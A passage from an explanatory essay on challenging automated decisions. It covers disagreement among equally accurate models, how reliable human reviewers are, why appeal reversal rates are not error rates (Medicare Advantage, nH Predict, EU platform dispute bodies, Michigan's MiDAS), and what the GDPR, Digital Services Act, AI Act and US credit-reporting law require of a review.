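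The premise has some support. In Marx and colleagues' example, for every person, three of the four models are right, so the majority is never wrong. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of medical predictions, found that models agree more about the cases they are more likely to get right. But this does not establish that the majority is right when the models disagree. Suppose a lender refuses applicants whose estimated default risk is above 20%. One applicant's true risk is 18%, but the lender's data leave out recent borrowers, who repay more often, so the models' estimates for her scatter around 22%. Most models will wrongly refuse her, and only the few with estimates below 20% will be correct.

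Models can also all agree and still be wrong. If the lender's file contains somebody else's debt, all 100 models may refuse the applicant, which makes the smaller share zero. The theorem does not apply to her because it assumes the data about her are true. A lender should not be able to answer her complaint about the debt by pointing out that all its models agree.

The Catalan results suggest that shared errors in outcome are common. Singh and Castillo's basic models were wrong about 35% of the test group. If the 78 models were about as accurate, two that disagreed about only 9% of people would both have been wrong about roughly 30%. Many of these errors may have occurred because it is hard to predict what someone will do over five years, so the predictions could still have been correct on the evidence.

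### Using other people's outcomes to find the inaccurate model

No one can know a single applicant's true risk of default, but a lender can count how many people in a large group defaulted. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) uses this to show that if two models disagree widely about many people, at least one is inaccurate, and that the lender can tell which from the data.

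Suppose models A and B give estimates more than ten percentage points apart for 20% of borrowers. Those borrowers fall into two groups, one for whom A's estimate is higher and one for whom B's is higher. At least one group must contain at least 10% of all borrowers. In that group, the models' average estimates are more than ten points apart, so the actual default rate must be at least five points away from one of them. If A's average is 30%, B's is 15% and the actual rate is 16%, then A's estimates for this group are on average 14 points too high.

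In general, let α be the share of people for whom the estimates differ by more than ε. For at least one group and one model,

(group's share of the population) × (actual rate − average estimate)² ≥ αε²/8.

With α = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.00025, which is the 10% share multiplied by the square of the five-point gap.

The lender can then correct model A by subtracting 14 points from its estimates for everyone in the group, which makes the model more accurate overall. The lender compares the two models again and repeats the process. Each correction reduces the error by at least a fixed amount, so after a limited number of steps the models agree about almost everyone.

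Frohnapfel and colleagues write that predictive multiplicity is inherent in machine learning and not a failure by the developer. Roth and colleagues reply in effect that it persists because developers usually restrict themselves to one type of model, and that two equally accurate models which disagree substantially can always be improved. A lender that finds wide disagreement should therefore try to reduce it before calling it unavoidable. The procedure for improving the models uses their predictions and not the underlying data, as *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) points out, so an outside reviewer could run it without knowing how either model works.

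The reviewer would still need to know what happened to the people in the group, and there will be few repayment records if model A refused most of them.

The procedure also establishes little about any one person. Roth and colleagues imagine Kasey, one of the 1% of people about whom two reconciled models still disagree, and accept that they can say nothing about his true probability. Agreement between the models would not reveal it either. They compare a world in which every day has a 50% chance of rain with one in which God chose the rainy days at random before time began. Records of past rain look the same in both worlds, although in the second the true chance for each day is either 0% or 100%.

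An applicant in the group that model A misjudged still has a useful argument. Suppose the lender refused her because A put her risk at 25%. The correction lowers that estimate to 11%, well below the cut-off. Her own risk could be higher than 11%, because the correction is right only on average. But the refusal is unsafe, since the lender relied on a model that greatly overstated the risk for her group.

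### Is a close call a mistake?

If a lender's cut-off is 20%, an applicant whose true risk is 21% is only just above it. Small changes in training will push some models' estimates of her risk below 20%, but refusing her is still correct on the evidence. Reversing every decision on which models disagree would therefore reverse many correct ones.

It would also create new borderline cases. Suppose the lender decides to approve anyone whom at least 30 of its 100 models would approve. An applicant with 29 approvals can now complain that a new set of models might have given her 31. The more lenient cut-off will also lead the lender to make more bad loans.

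Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the models produces. Their basic models wrongly predicted reoffending for 43% of the people who did not reoffend, and the lowest-score policy reduced this to 28%. But the share of reoffenders missed rose from 17% to 31%. In the test group, about 200 fewer people were wrongly predicted to reoffend, and nearly 80 more reoffenders were missed. The average of the accuracy rates for reoffenders and non-reoffenders barely changed, from 70.0% to 70.6%, roughly as one would expect if the policy mainly moved the cut-off.

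Singh and Castillo defend the policy, which they call a "built-in appeal", on the grounds that a high score can keep someone in prison, prisoners usually cannot see how the score works, and doubt in a punitive decision should favour the person punished. That is a good argument for a more lenient cut-off in prisons, but it does not show that the higher scores were mistakes. The policy may also have done unusually well here because about 55% of the training cases were reoffenders, compared with 29% in the test group, which probably made the models overestimate the risk of reoffending.

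The objection about close calls is much weaker if the models' estimates are far apart. In the table, two applicants each have 70 models against them and 30 in their favour. The last column uses the figures for the lender described earlier, which loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan.

| Applicant | Estimate from 70 models | Estimate from 30 models | Lender's expected loss from refusing if the lower estimate is right |
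|---|---|---|---|
| Close call | 21% | 19% | 0.05 of the profit on a repaid loan |
| Wide disagreement | 40% | 9% | 0.55 of the profit on a repaid loan |

Mistakenly refusing the first applicant would cost the lender almost nothing. The models disagree about whether the second is a very good risk or a very bad one, and a slightly different cut-off would not resolve that. A reviewer should therefore ask for the estimates as well as the number of models on each side. The applicants may see it differently, because losing the loan could hurt both equally.

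### Abstaining, human review and lotteries

An institution could also decline to use its models when they disagree. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) proposes training many models on resampled data and giving an answer only if two models picked at random are likely enough to agree. With a 70–30 split, the chance that two of the 100 models agree is 58%. If the required chance is 75%, at least 86 of the 100 must give the same answer. Taking a majority vote does not solve the problem, because training a new set of models can easily reverse a close vote.

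This rule also has a boundary, but it does less harm than the lender's cut-off, which separates approval from refusal. An applicant just on the wrong side of this boundary gets an automated answer instead of a different kind of decision. Somebody still has to decide the cases that the system leaves open, and the applicant gains nothing if the lender treats "no answer" as a refusal. For an accusation of cheating, abstaining can mean dropping the case unless there is other evidence.

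The usual suggestion is to send cases where the models disagree to a person. Frohnapfel and colleagues want developers to tell the organisations that use their systems about conflicting predictions, so that people can review those cases. Roth and colleagues suggest giving someone like Kasey an expert panel or the benefit of the doubt, and argue that this is practical because few people are in his position. Whether it is practical depends on how much the models disagree. In Catalonia, a panel that considered every case on which the models were not unanimous would review about 30% of releases.

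Human review can stop arbitrary differences between models from affecting the result. In Lee and colleagues' field experiment, admissions officers assessed 19,545 applications, and the researchers randomly chose which of two models' scores the officers saw. Showing officers the more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission on average, even when the two models disagreed substantially. But the officers also had essays, references and school records, and the university never used the score as a cut-off. Staff who see little besides a score may follow it more closely. The experiment does not show that the officers made good decisions, or that two officers would have made the same decision about the same applicant.

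If there are not enough places or grants for everyone with a good claim, the institution could draw lots. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) bases this on the philosopher John Broome's view that a lottery respects the claims of people who get nothing, because they had a chance. Developers who choose a random seed already run a kind of lottery without telling anyone, and *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) compares such choices to a coin flip during model design. An open lottery at least lets applicants know how the institution chose between them. It can also prevent the same people from losing every time, which can happen if many employers use one model.

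Singh and Castillo note that the people affected often dislike random decisions. A lottery is also hard to justify when nothing is scarce. A university can clear every student whose guilt is in doubt, so it has no reason to punish some of them at random.

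## How reliable are reviewers, and what do reversal rates reveal?

Having a person review a disputed decision helps only if that person can catch the software's mistakes. Without ground truth, nobody can check whether the reviewer is right. Institutions tend to cite how often reviewers agree with each other and how often they reverse the original decision instead, but both figures are less informative than they look.

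### What agreement can establish

Suppose two reviewers separately decide the same 100 accusations of cheating and disagree about 20 of them. One reviewer must be wrong in each disagreement, so together they have made at least 20 mistakes in 200 decisions, and their average accuracy is at most 90%. One of them could still be right every time if the other made all 20 mistakes.

The other 80 cases, where the reviewers agreed, set no useful lower limit on their accuracy, because the record looks the same whether both were right or both were wrong. If they were wrong in all 80, their average accuracy would be 10%. That is far-fetched, but it is plausible that they were wrong together in some of them. For example, two reviewers who both find fluent English from a foreign student suspicious will agree with each other and make the same mistake.

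Some agreement also happens by chance. If two reviewers each uphold 90% of decisions at random, without reading the files, they will agree 82% of the time.

### Estimating how often juries are right

*Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts* (Spencer, 2007) shows how much more can be learned with a few assumptions. Spencer used data on 290 American criminal trials from 2000 and 2001 in which the judge told researchers what verdict he or she would have given without a jury. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*, by Hannaford-Agor, Eisenberg and colleagues, had found that judges and juries agreed about as often in these trials as in a study from the 1950s. The agreement rate was 77%, compared with the 62% expected by chance.

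Spencer does not assume that the judge was right. Suppose instead that judges and juries are equally accurate, each with probability *p* of being right, and that their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate *a* is

*a* = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²,

which gives

*p* = ½ (1 ± √(2*a* − 1)).

With *a* = 0.769, *p* is either 87% or 13%. The data cannot rule out 13%, because juries and judges would agree equally often whether both were right 87% or 13% of the time. Spencer uses 87% and treats it as an upper limit.

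The estimate of jury accuracy is an upper bound only if judges are at least as accurate as juries on average, and if the mistakes of judges and juries are independent or tend to coincide. Spencer finds both conditions plausible, since judges have more experience and hear the same misleading witnesses as juries. If judges were ten percentage points more accurate than juries, the estimate for juries would fall to 82%.

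Judges and juries disagreed in 23% of the trials. At least one of them was wrong each time they disagreed, so their average accuracy was at most 88%. If juries are no better than judges, that limit applies to juries too. Assuming that judges and juries make mistakes independently lowers the limit by only about two points, so the condition about shared mistakes adds little.

To separate wrongful convictions from wrongful acquittals, Spencer needed stronger assumptions. He added the judges' and jurors' ratings of the strength of the evidence, and assumed that the judge's and jury's verdicts were independent given these ratings and the truth. Under that model, about 10% of the people whom juries convicted were not guilty, with a standard error of three points. He acknowledges that the assumption ignores strong but misleading evidence, and a convincing computer error would probably look like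 that. It is also unclear whether "not guilty" in the model means that the person did not commit the crime or that the prosecution had not proved it. The trials were not a random sample, so the figures do not describe American juries in general.

A review body could still copy the basic method by having two people independently decide a sample of cases, and it should report the results for hard cases separately. In part of the 1950s data, judge and jury agreed in 614 of the 675 trials where the judge thought the evidence clear (91%), but in only 307 of the 516 that the judge called close (59%). In the close trials, the average accuracy of judge and jury cannot have been above 80%. Disputes that reach a review body are probably more like the close trials.

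### Reviewers who have seen the system's answer

In most complaints, the reviewer already knows what the system decided. Experiments on how this knowledge affects people's judgment need cases with a known answer, so many come from medicine.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced gave the correct grade 82% and 46% of the time, respectively.

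Training people to use AI does not solve the problem. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, randomly divided 44 doctors into two groups and gave them six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. One group received sound advice on all six cases, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three. The first group scored 85% on average and the second scored 73%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points.

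One remedy is to make reviewers decide before they see the system's answer, but the evidence for it is mixed. Everett and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested both orders with 70 clinicians. They averaged 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first, 82% when they gave their own first, and 75% with conventional resources alone. The difference between the two orders could easily have been due to chance. The AI scored 90% by itself, so the clinicians had few errors to catch, and the experiment is a weak test of whether deciding first protects against a bad system.

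In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, so deciding first didn't make them better at telling good advice from bad.

That independence is still worth having, because a reviewer who reads the detector's score before upholding the finding may be doing little more than repeating it. If she records her own view of the essay and the drafts before seeing the score, the university has two separate opinions and can count how often they conflict.

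### Describing the facts and judging the violation

Reviewers' answers also depend on what they are asked. Balagopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, compared two ways of labelling the same material. One group reported factual features of dogs in photographs, such as whether a dog looked aggressive, without knowing how their answers would be used. The other group read a housing rule against aggressive dogs and judged whether each dog broke it. The researchers then applied the rule to the first group's descriptions.

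People who judged violations directly found fewer than the descriptions implied. According to MIT's news release on the study, the gap ranged from 8% for photographs of clothing judged under a dress code to 20% for the dogs. People seem more cautious about saying a feature is present when they know it will count against someone. The study also found that models trained on the descriptions gave significantly different judgements from models trained on direct judgements.

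A platform that trains its software on descriptions but asks its appeal staff to judge violations should therefore expect reversals even if everyone sees the same thing in the picture. Giving the staff a checklist of features could reduce these reversals, but only by making the staff as strict as the software. Before anyone counts such a reversal as an error, the platform has to decide whether a picture breaks its rule by having certain features or only if a person judges it to be a violation.

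### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Suppose an agency refuses 100,000 applications, 1,000 people appeal, and reviewers reverse 800 of the refusals. The reversal rate is 80%, but nobody has reviewed the other 99,000 refusals, so we can't conclude that 80% of all the refusals were wrong.

Assume that every review was right. If all the refusals that nobody appealed were correct, 800 of the 100,000 were wrong, or 0.8%. If they were all incorrect, 99,800 were wrong, or 99.8%. In general, if a share *s* of refusals goes to appeal and reviewers reverse a share *r* of those, the share of wrong refusals lies between

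*s* × *r*  and  *s* × *r* + (1 − *s*).

The width of this range is 1 − *s*, the share that nobody appealed. More accurate reviewers cannot narrow it.

Shavell argues that people who have good reason to complain are more likely to appeal. If so, the reversal rate would be higher than if everyone appealed. But illness, poor English or a short deadline may stop people whose cases are just as strong. The size of these effects can't be determined from the appeal figures.

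### Appeals against American health insurers

Medicare Advantage plans are private health plans that the US government pays for, mainly for people over 65. Patients often need the insurer's approval before treatment. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health research organisation KFF, reports that insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests in 2024, 7.7% of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of these refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those appealed.

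| Refusals | Share appealed | Share of appeals reversed | Fewest that could be wrong | Most that could be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 1% | 80% | 0.8% | 99.8% |
| All Medicare Advantage insurers, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 97.8% |
| Kaiser, 2024 | 1.6% | 51.0% | 0.8% | 99.2% |

Even the minimum of 9.3% depends on what "wrong" means. KFF notes that some of the original requests may have lacked documents the insurer needed. If a doctor sends a missing scan with the appeal and it shows that the treatment was necessary, the insurer may still have been right to refuse based on the documents it had.

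The rates also vary too much between insurers to be a basis for ranking the insurers. Centene reversed 95.5% of the refusals that patients appealed, and Kaiser reversed 51.0%. Centene may refuse more treatment that it should approve, or it may be quicker to admit a mistake. The appeals procedure could explain part of the variation. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and the health department's inspector general has suggested that this encourages insurers to look harder the first time. In 2025 insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, compared with 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% in the subsidised insurance marketplaces, neither of which has this automatic check.

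Those later figures come from KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). The fall from 80.7% to 67% does not show that insurers' refusals improved, because the 2025 figure covers only the largest insurers and non-urgent requests. The insurers also did not have to publish how many appeals they received, so nobody can calculate even the wide ranges in the table. An insurer that reports reversing 0% of appeals may have rejected them all or received none.

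None of these figures separates refusals made with software from those made without it, so they describe how insurers behave and cannot measure the accuracy of any particular program.

### The "90% error rate" of nH Predict

Patients insured by UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, and the families of patients who have died are suing the company in Minnesota. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) accuses UnitedHealth of cutting off nursing and rehabilitation care based on nH Predict, a program that estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital. The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth knows the program "has a 90% error rate".

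This figure rests on an allegation that over 90% of refusals are reversed, either within the company or by federal administrative judges. The plaintiffs plead it "upon information and belief", meaning they believe it but do not claim to know it first-hand. They also say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If both numbers were right, the share of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%.

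The 0.2% is also doubtful, because the plaintiffs' source for it is about marketplace plans, a different kind of insurance. Across Medicare Advantage, the share of refusals appealed has been many times higher. And a reversal does not directly test the program. If nH Predict estimates that a patient needs 17 days and a judge allows 20, the refusal to pay for the last three days was wrong, but the estimate was fairly close.

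UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, denies these allegations and adds that the claim about reversals appears to rest on data for the whole market. John Hilton's *Minnesota judge: lawsuit over UnitedHealth use of AI can continue* reports that the judge has let a claim for breach of contract continue and dismissed others, including negligence. The plaintiffs may not need an error rate to win the contract claim, since they argue that the company promised an individual assessment but left it to a program.

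The plaintiffs also allege that UnitedHealth told staff to keep nursing-home stays within 1% of the length nH Predict had projected, and disciplined or dismissed those who did not. UnitedHealth denies this too. If it is true, the staff's agreement with nH Predict is no evidence that its estimates were good. The company's records may settle the point. Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* reports that in March 2026 the judge ordered the company to disclose internal documents on whether it had designed the technology to override doctors' judgement. The court was still setting the timetable in September, according to Georgetown Law's litigation tracker.

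### Reversals without a review

In the European Union, people can take disputes over social media posts and accounts to independent bodies, whose decisions do not bind the platforms. The published reversal rates are high, but in many of the reversed cases, nobody looked at the post.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) gives the clearest figures. The Centre, based in Dublin, asks the platform for the disputed content. If the platform does not supply it within 30 days, the Centre may decide for the user by default. Between April 2025 and March 2026 it made the following decisions:

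| Decision | Number | Share of all decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed after reviewing the content | 1,714 | 17% |
| Upheld after reviewing the content | 1,193 | 12% |
| Reversed by default | 7,378 | 72% |

The Centre reversed 88% of the platforms' decisions overall, but only 59% of those it reviewed. The 88% includes default reversals, which are a reasonable way to treat a party that holds the evidence and will not produce it, but give no information about whether the platform was right. If the Centre had seen all the content, it might have reversed anywhere from 17% to 88% of the decisions.

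The problem is worst for suspended accounts. The Centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about them but could review fewer than 150, and it reversed only 35% of those. A news report that combined default reversals with reversals after review would give these users far too much hope. RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster, reported that platforms lost more than three-quarters of the Centre's first decisions, but also that about two-thirds of those losses were defaults. The Centre therefore reversed only a little over half of the decisions it actually reviewed.

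Even the 59% reversal rate depends on who complained. Three campaigning organisations submitted more than 1,000 of the disputes the Centre reviewed, all about posts that platforms had left up, and the Centre reversed 68% of them. Without these cases, the overall rate would be closer to 54%. The organisations were looking for posts that broke the rules, so careful campaigners would be expected to have a high reversal rate however good or bad the platforms' moderation was in general.

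A second body, User Rights in Berlin, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings, but in 72.1% of those where it examined the substance. Both figures come from *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, which also reports that User Rights decided 66% of disputes over restricted content on the basis of missing information, nearly always for the complainant. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, and their co-authors work for a company that sells moderation software and advice. They therefore have an interest in showing that outside review is valuable, though they do publish the lower figure.

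The platforms' own complaint systems reverse decisions far less often than outside bodies do. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) cites a European Commission figure of about 30% of 165 million contested decisions reversed. The gap does not prove that either set of reviewers is more accurate, because they review different cases. Users who go to an outside body have usually failed to persuade the platform first.

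It is also unclear who was wrong when the Centre and a platform disagreed. The Centre asks whether the platform followed its own policies, and whether a joke counts as hate speech is partly a matter of judgement. If each post had one right answer, disagreement in 59% of cases would mean that the Centre and the platforms had an average accuracy of at most 70.5% on these posts, but not how many of the mistakes each made. The Centre's independence is a good reason to trust it more than a platform judging itself, but the Centre has not published a test of how often two of its reviewers agree.

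### Checking decisions that nobody appealed

An institution can narrow the range by re-examining a random sample of the decisions that nobody challenged. Suppose the agency with 100,000 refusals picks 400 of the 99,000 that went unappealed, and reviewers find 40 of them wrong. The estimate for all refusals is then about 11%, with a margin of error from roughly 8% to 14%, compared with a range of 0.8% to 99.8% without the sample.

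The US health department's inspector general also had staff and doctors review a random sample of 250 Medicare Advantage refusals, made by 15 large insurers in one week of June 2019. It reported in 2022 that 13% of such refusals were for care that met Medicare's coverage rules. In the same year, insurers reversed more than 80% of the refusals that patients appealed. The two figures are compatible because the second covers only appealed refusals.

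A random check, or a review of every case, can also reveal that an error rate is much higher than anyone had admitted. Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to accuse people of benefit fraud, often without any human involvement. After lawsuits and pressure from Congress, the agency reviewed the cases, including those of people who had never appealed. In 2017 it reported that it had reversed 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings that the computer had made alone. Because the agency reviewed the whole group, this rate, like one from a random sample, did not depend on which people chose to appeal.

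Random selection matters even when the agency selects the cases. An earlier, partial review had covered 22,427 of the computer's findings and reversed 93% of them. Applying that rate to the remaining findings would have overestimated the total.

The agency also re-examined 22,589 findings in which staff had played some part, and reversed 44%. Human involvement may have prevented many mistakes. But staff did not receive cases at random, and theirs may have had better evidence. The second reviewers may also have been less willing to contradict a colleague than a computer, in which case they repeated some of their colleagues' mistakes.

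A reversal in Michigan meant that the agency could not support its accusation of fraud. Some of the people whose cases were reversed may still have been overpaid because of an honest mistake, and a few may have lied without leaving evidence. The 85% reversal rate is therefore a better measure of how many findings were unsupported than of how many people were innocent.

Reviewers' mistakes distort the measured error rate most when few of the original decisions are wrong. Suppose 2% of an agency's refusals are wrong, and reviewers checking a sample misjudge one case in ten, whether the refusal was right or wrong. They will correctly mark 1.8% of the refusals as wrong and mistakenly mark another 9.8%, so the measured error rate will be 11.6%, nearly six times the true one. An agency with a result like this should have a second person decide the same sample without seeing the first reviewer's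 answers. If the two disagree on about 18% of the cases, much of the apparent error is probably theirs.

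## What does current law require of a review, and what follows a reversal?

By December 2026, people in Europe, Britain and the United States often had the right to have an automated decision reviewed. The laws that grant this right mostly do not say when the reviewer must change the decision or who loses if the evidence is inconclusive, which are the questions that matter in a hard case. An American law on credit files, more than fifty years old, is clearer on both than most of the newer laws.

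### The right to contest in European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that affect a person legally or in a similarly serious way. An organisation may make such decisions if it needs them for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or another law authorises them. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, Article 22(3) gives the person at least the right to have a human intervene, to express their view and to contest the decision.

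The article does not specify what should happen after an applicant contests a decision. A bank that considers her complaint carefully and refuses her again has apparently complied, whichever test its reviewer used.

The GDPR helps her slightly more with the burden of proof. Organisations must be able to demonstrate that they follow its principles, one of which is that personal data must be accurate. She can therefore argue that the bank must show that a debt on her file is hers. It would be much harder to argue that the bank must show she would have defaulted, because a forecast is not inaccurate merely because nobody can confirm it.

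Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice have made the right easier to use. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a lender refused someone a loan after receiving a low score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency, which could explain the score, would owe the applicant nothing under Article 22, and the lender would have to answer for a score it could not explain.

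In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to a clear explanation of how the credit agency had used her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. It suggested the agency could tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the agency claims that the information is a trade secret, it must disclose the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the customer's right to an explanation against the agency's interest in secrecy.

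The court linked this right to the right to contest, since people cannot easily challenge a decision they do not understand. But its suggestion amounts to a counterfactual explanation, which can point to a mistake without showing that it occurred in the applicant's own case. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already entitles people to the stronger kinds of evidence they recommend, including disagreement between models. Even if they are right, the GDPR sets no threshold for how much of that evidence is enough to overturn a decision.

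### Posts, high-risk systems and platform work

Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to setting a standard for overturning decisions. Online platforms, except small ones, must let users complain free of charge for at least six months after a decision to remove a post or suspend an account. People who reported a post that the platform left up can complain too. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on these complaints, and platforms may not leave them to software alone.

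The platform must reverse its decision if the complaint contains "sufficient grounds" to consider that the post was neither illegal nor against the platform's rules. This resembles a proof-of-error test, although the Act does not say how certain the platform must be. The platform must also reverse a penalty such as a suspension if the complaint contains information "indicating" that the user's conduct did not warrant it. That wording seems to require less than proof, and a user could reasonably read it as closer to the unsafety test.

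Article 21 lets users go to an independent dispute body. It sets no standard for overturning a decision and no burden of proof, so each body has to work these out. Appeals Centre Europe, for example, decides for the user when a platform withholds the content. The body's decision does not bind the platform. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees, and if she loses, she has to pay the platform's costs only if she acted in bad faith.

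Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of a decision, but not to a review of it. It covers decisions based on certain high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits. The person affected may ask the organisation responsible what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The high-risk list includes software that monitors students for cheating during tests, but it is doubtful whether a detector that scores an essay written at home is covered.

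Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties on high-risk systems of this kind until December 2027, but Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it arguably already applies. An organisation could reply that nobody has to treat a system as high-risk until the postponed rules take effect.

The Platform Work Directive protects couriers, drivers and others who find work through apps. Under Article 11, a worker can ask the platform to review a decision that an automated system made or supported, and the platform must send a reasoned written reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is no longer possible, pay compensation. It must also take steps to prevent similar decisions, which can mean changing the system or ending its use.

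This is a standard for overturning decisions, but it concerns rights rather than facts. A courier whose account the platform closed for fraud can use it if he had a right to an explanation and received none. It is less clear whether he can use it if the platform followed every procedure but was wrong about the fraud. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. If a country is late, workers there generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company.

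### Britain and California

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, allows organisations to make most significant decisions by computer alone, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention, and contest it, but the Act sets no standard for overturning it.

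These protections apply only if no human was meaningfully involved in the decision. A parent who lost child benefit in an exercise like HMRC's could now argue that staff who merely act on a software match are not meaningfully involved. The British data protection regulator has long advised that anyone reviewing an automated decision should have the authority and ability to change it.

California's privacy regulator has made rules on automated decisions that businesses must follow from 1 January 2027. They cover significant decisions, such as those on loans, housing, jobs and education, where technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. People can opt out, but a business may refuse if it offers an appeal to a human who understands the system's output and can overturn the decision. The reviewer must consider what the person appealing submits, but the rules do not specify what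 that person has to show. The rules do not cover public agencies or most universities, because the underlying privacy law applies to businesses.

### When information "cannot be verified"

The US Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 governs the files that credit agencies keep on people. If someone disputes an item in her file, the agency must investigate free of charge, usually within 30 days. It passes the dispute to the supplier of the information, typically a lender or debt collector, which must also investigate. If the item proves inaccurate or incomplete, or "cannot be verified", the agency must delete or correct it.

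Suppose a debt collector reports that a woman owes $4,000 on a credit card, and she says the account was never hers. The collector bought the debt from another collector, and neither company has the original application. Neither the woman nor the collector can prove whether she opened the account. Under the Act, the agency should delete the debt from her file without anyone deciding whether she owed the money, whereas a proof-of-error test would leave it there.

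The rule gives lenders a reason to keep their records. The agency also cannot put the item back unless the supplier certifies that it is complete and accurate. If the agency does put the item back, it must tell the consumer.

The protection this gives depends on what "verified" means. Suppose consumers dispute 1,000 debts, 200 of which are wrong, and they can prove the error in 50 of those 200. Creditors have documents for 720 of the 800 genuine debts and for none of the wrong ones.

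| What keeps a disputed debt on file | Wrong debts left on file | Genuine debts deleted |
|---|---|---|
| The consumer has not proved it wrong | 150 | 0 |
| The creditor has documents for it | 0 | 80 |
| It matches the creditor's own database, and the consumer has not proved it wrong | 150 | 0 |

If "verified" only means that the creditor's database contains the same entry, the rule achieves nothing in this example, because the error came from that database. The Post Office made a similar mistake when it used Horizon's own figures to confirm that those figures were correct.

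American courts have partly recognised this. In *Johnson v. MBNA* (2004), a bank reported that Linda Johnson was jointly responsible for her husband's credit card debt. She said she was only an authorised user. The bank no longer had the original application, and it confirmed its report after comparing her details with its computer records. A federal appeals court upheld a jury's award of $90,300 and said the bank could at least have told the credit agencies that it could not conclusively verify her responsibility. In *Hinkle v. Midland* (2016), another appeals court held that a jury could find against a debt buyer that reported disputed debts as verified after checking only its own data.

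Under other rulings, a consumer who sues over an inadequate investigation must usually show that the item was in fact inaccurate. In *Felts v. Wells Fargo* (2018), the court that had decided *Hinkle* held that a consumer cannot win against a lender without showing that a reasonable investigation would have found the report inaccurate or incomplete. The Act entitles the woman with the $4,000 debt to have it deleted without proving an error, but if the agency refuses, she may have to prove one in court. Federal regulators can also enforce the Act, though they are unlikely to take up one person's dispute.

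Courts have also limited which disputes count. In *DeAndrade v. Trans Union* (2008), a consumer claimed that fraud had made a mortgage on his file invalid, and the court held that a credit agency did not have to settle that legal question. *Sessa v. Trans Union* (2023) allows claims over legal errors as well as factual ones, but only if the error is "objectively and readily verifiable". That condition is awkward because the statute also protects people against information nobody can verify. Under *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), people whose misleading files never reached a lender or other business generally cannot claim damages in federal court.

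There are good reasons for some limits. Credit agencies are not courts, and companies that promise to repair people's credit can dispute genuine debts in bulk, hoping that lenders won't answer in time. In the example above, if people disputed another 2,000 debts they really owed and creditors lacked documents for a tenth of them, the strict rule would delete 280 genuine debts to remove 150 more wrong ones. The Act lets agencies reject frivolous disputes, but a false dispute can look much like an honest one.

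The rule could work for other records of past events, such as a report that a tenant damaged a flat, but not for predictions. Nobody can verify that an applicant will default, so a lender that had to delete every unverifiable prediction could not use predictions at all. Deleting a wrong debt also does not oblige the lender to reconsider its refusal, so the applicant has to apply again.

| Law | Does it grant a review? | Does it say when the decision must change? | Who carries the burden? |
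|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | Yes, by the organisation | No | Not stated, but the organisation must be able to show that its data are accurate |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20 | Yes, by the platform | Yes, on "sufficient grounds" | Mostly the user, whose complaint must contain the grounds |
| Digital Services Act, Article 21 | Yes, by an outside body, without binding force | No | Not stated |
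| AI Act, Article 86 | No, only an explanation | No | Not stated |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | Yes, by the platform | Yes, if it infringed the worker's rights | Not stated |
| UK Act of 2025 | Yes, by the organisation | No | Not stated |
| California's rules, from 2027 | Sometimes, as an alternative to opting out | No | Not stated |
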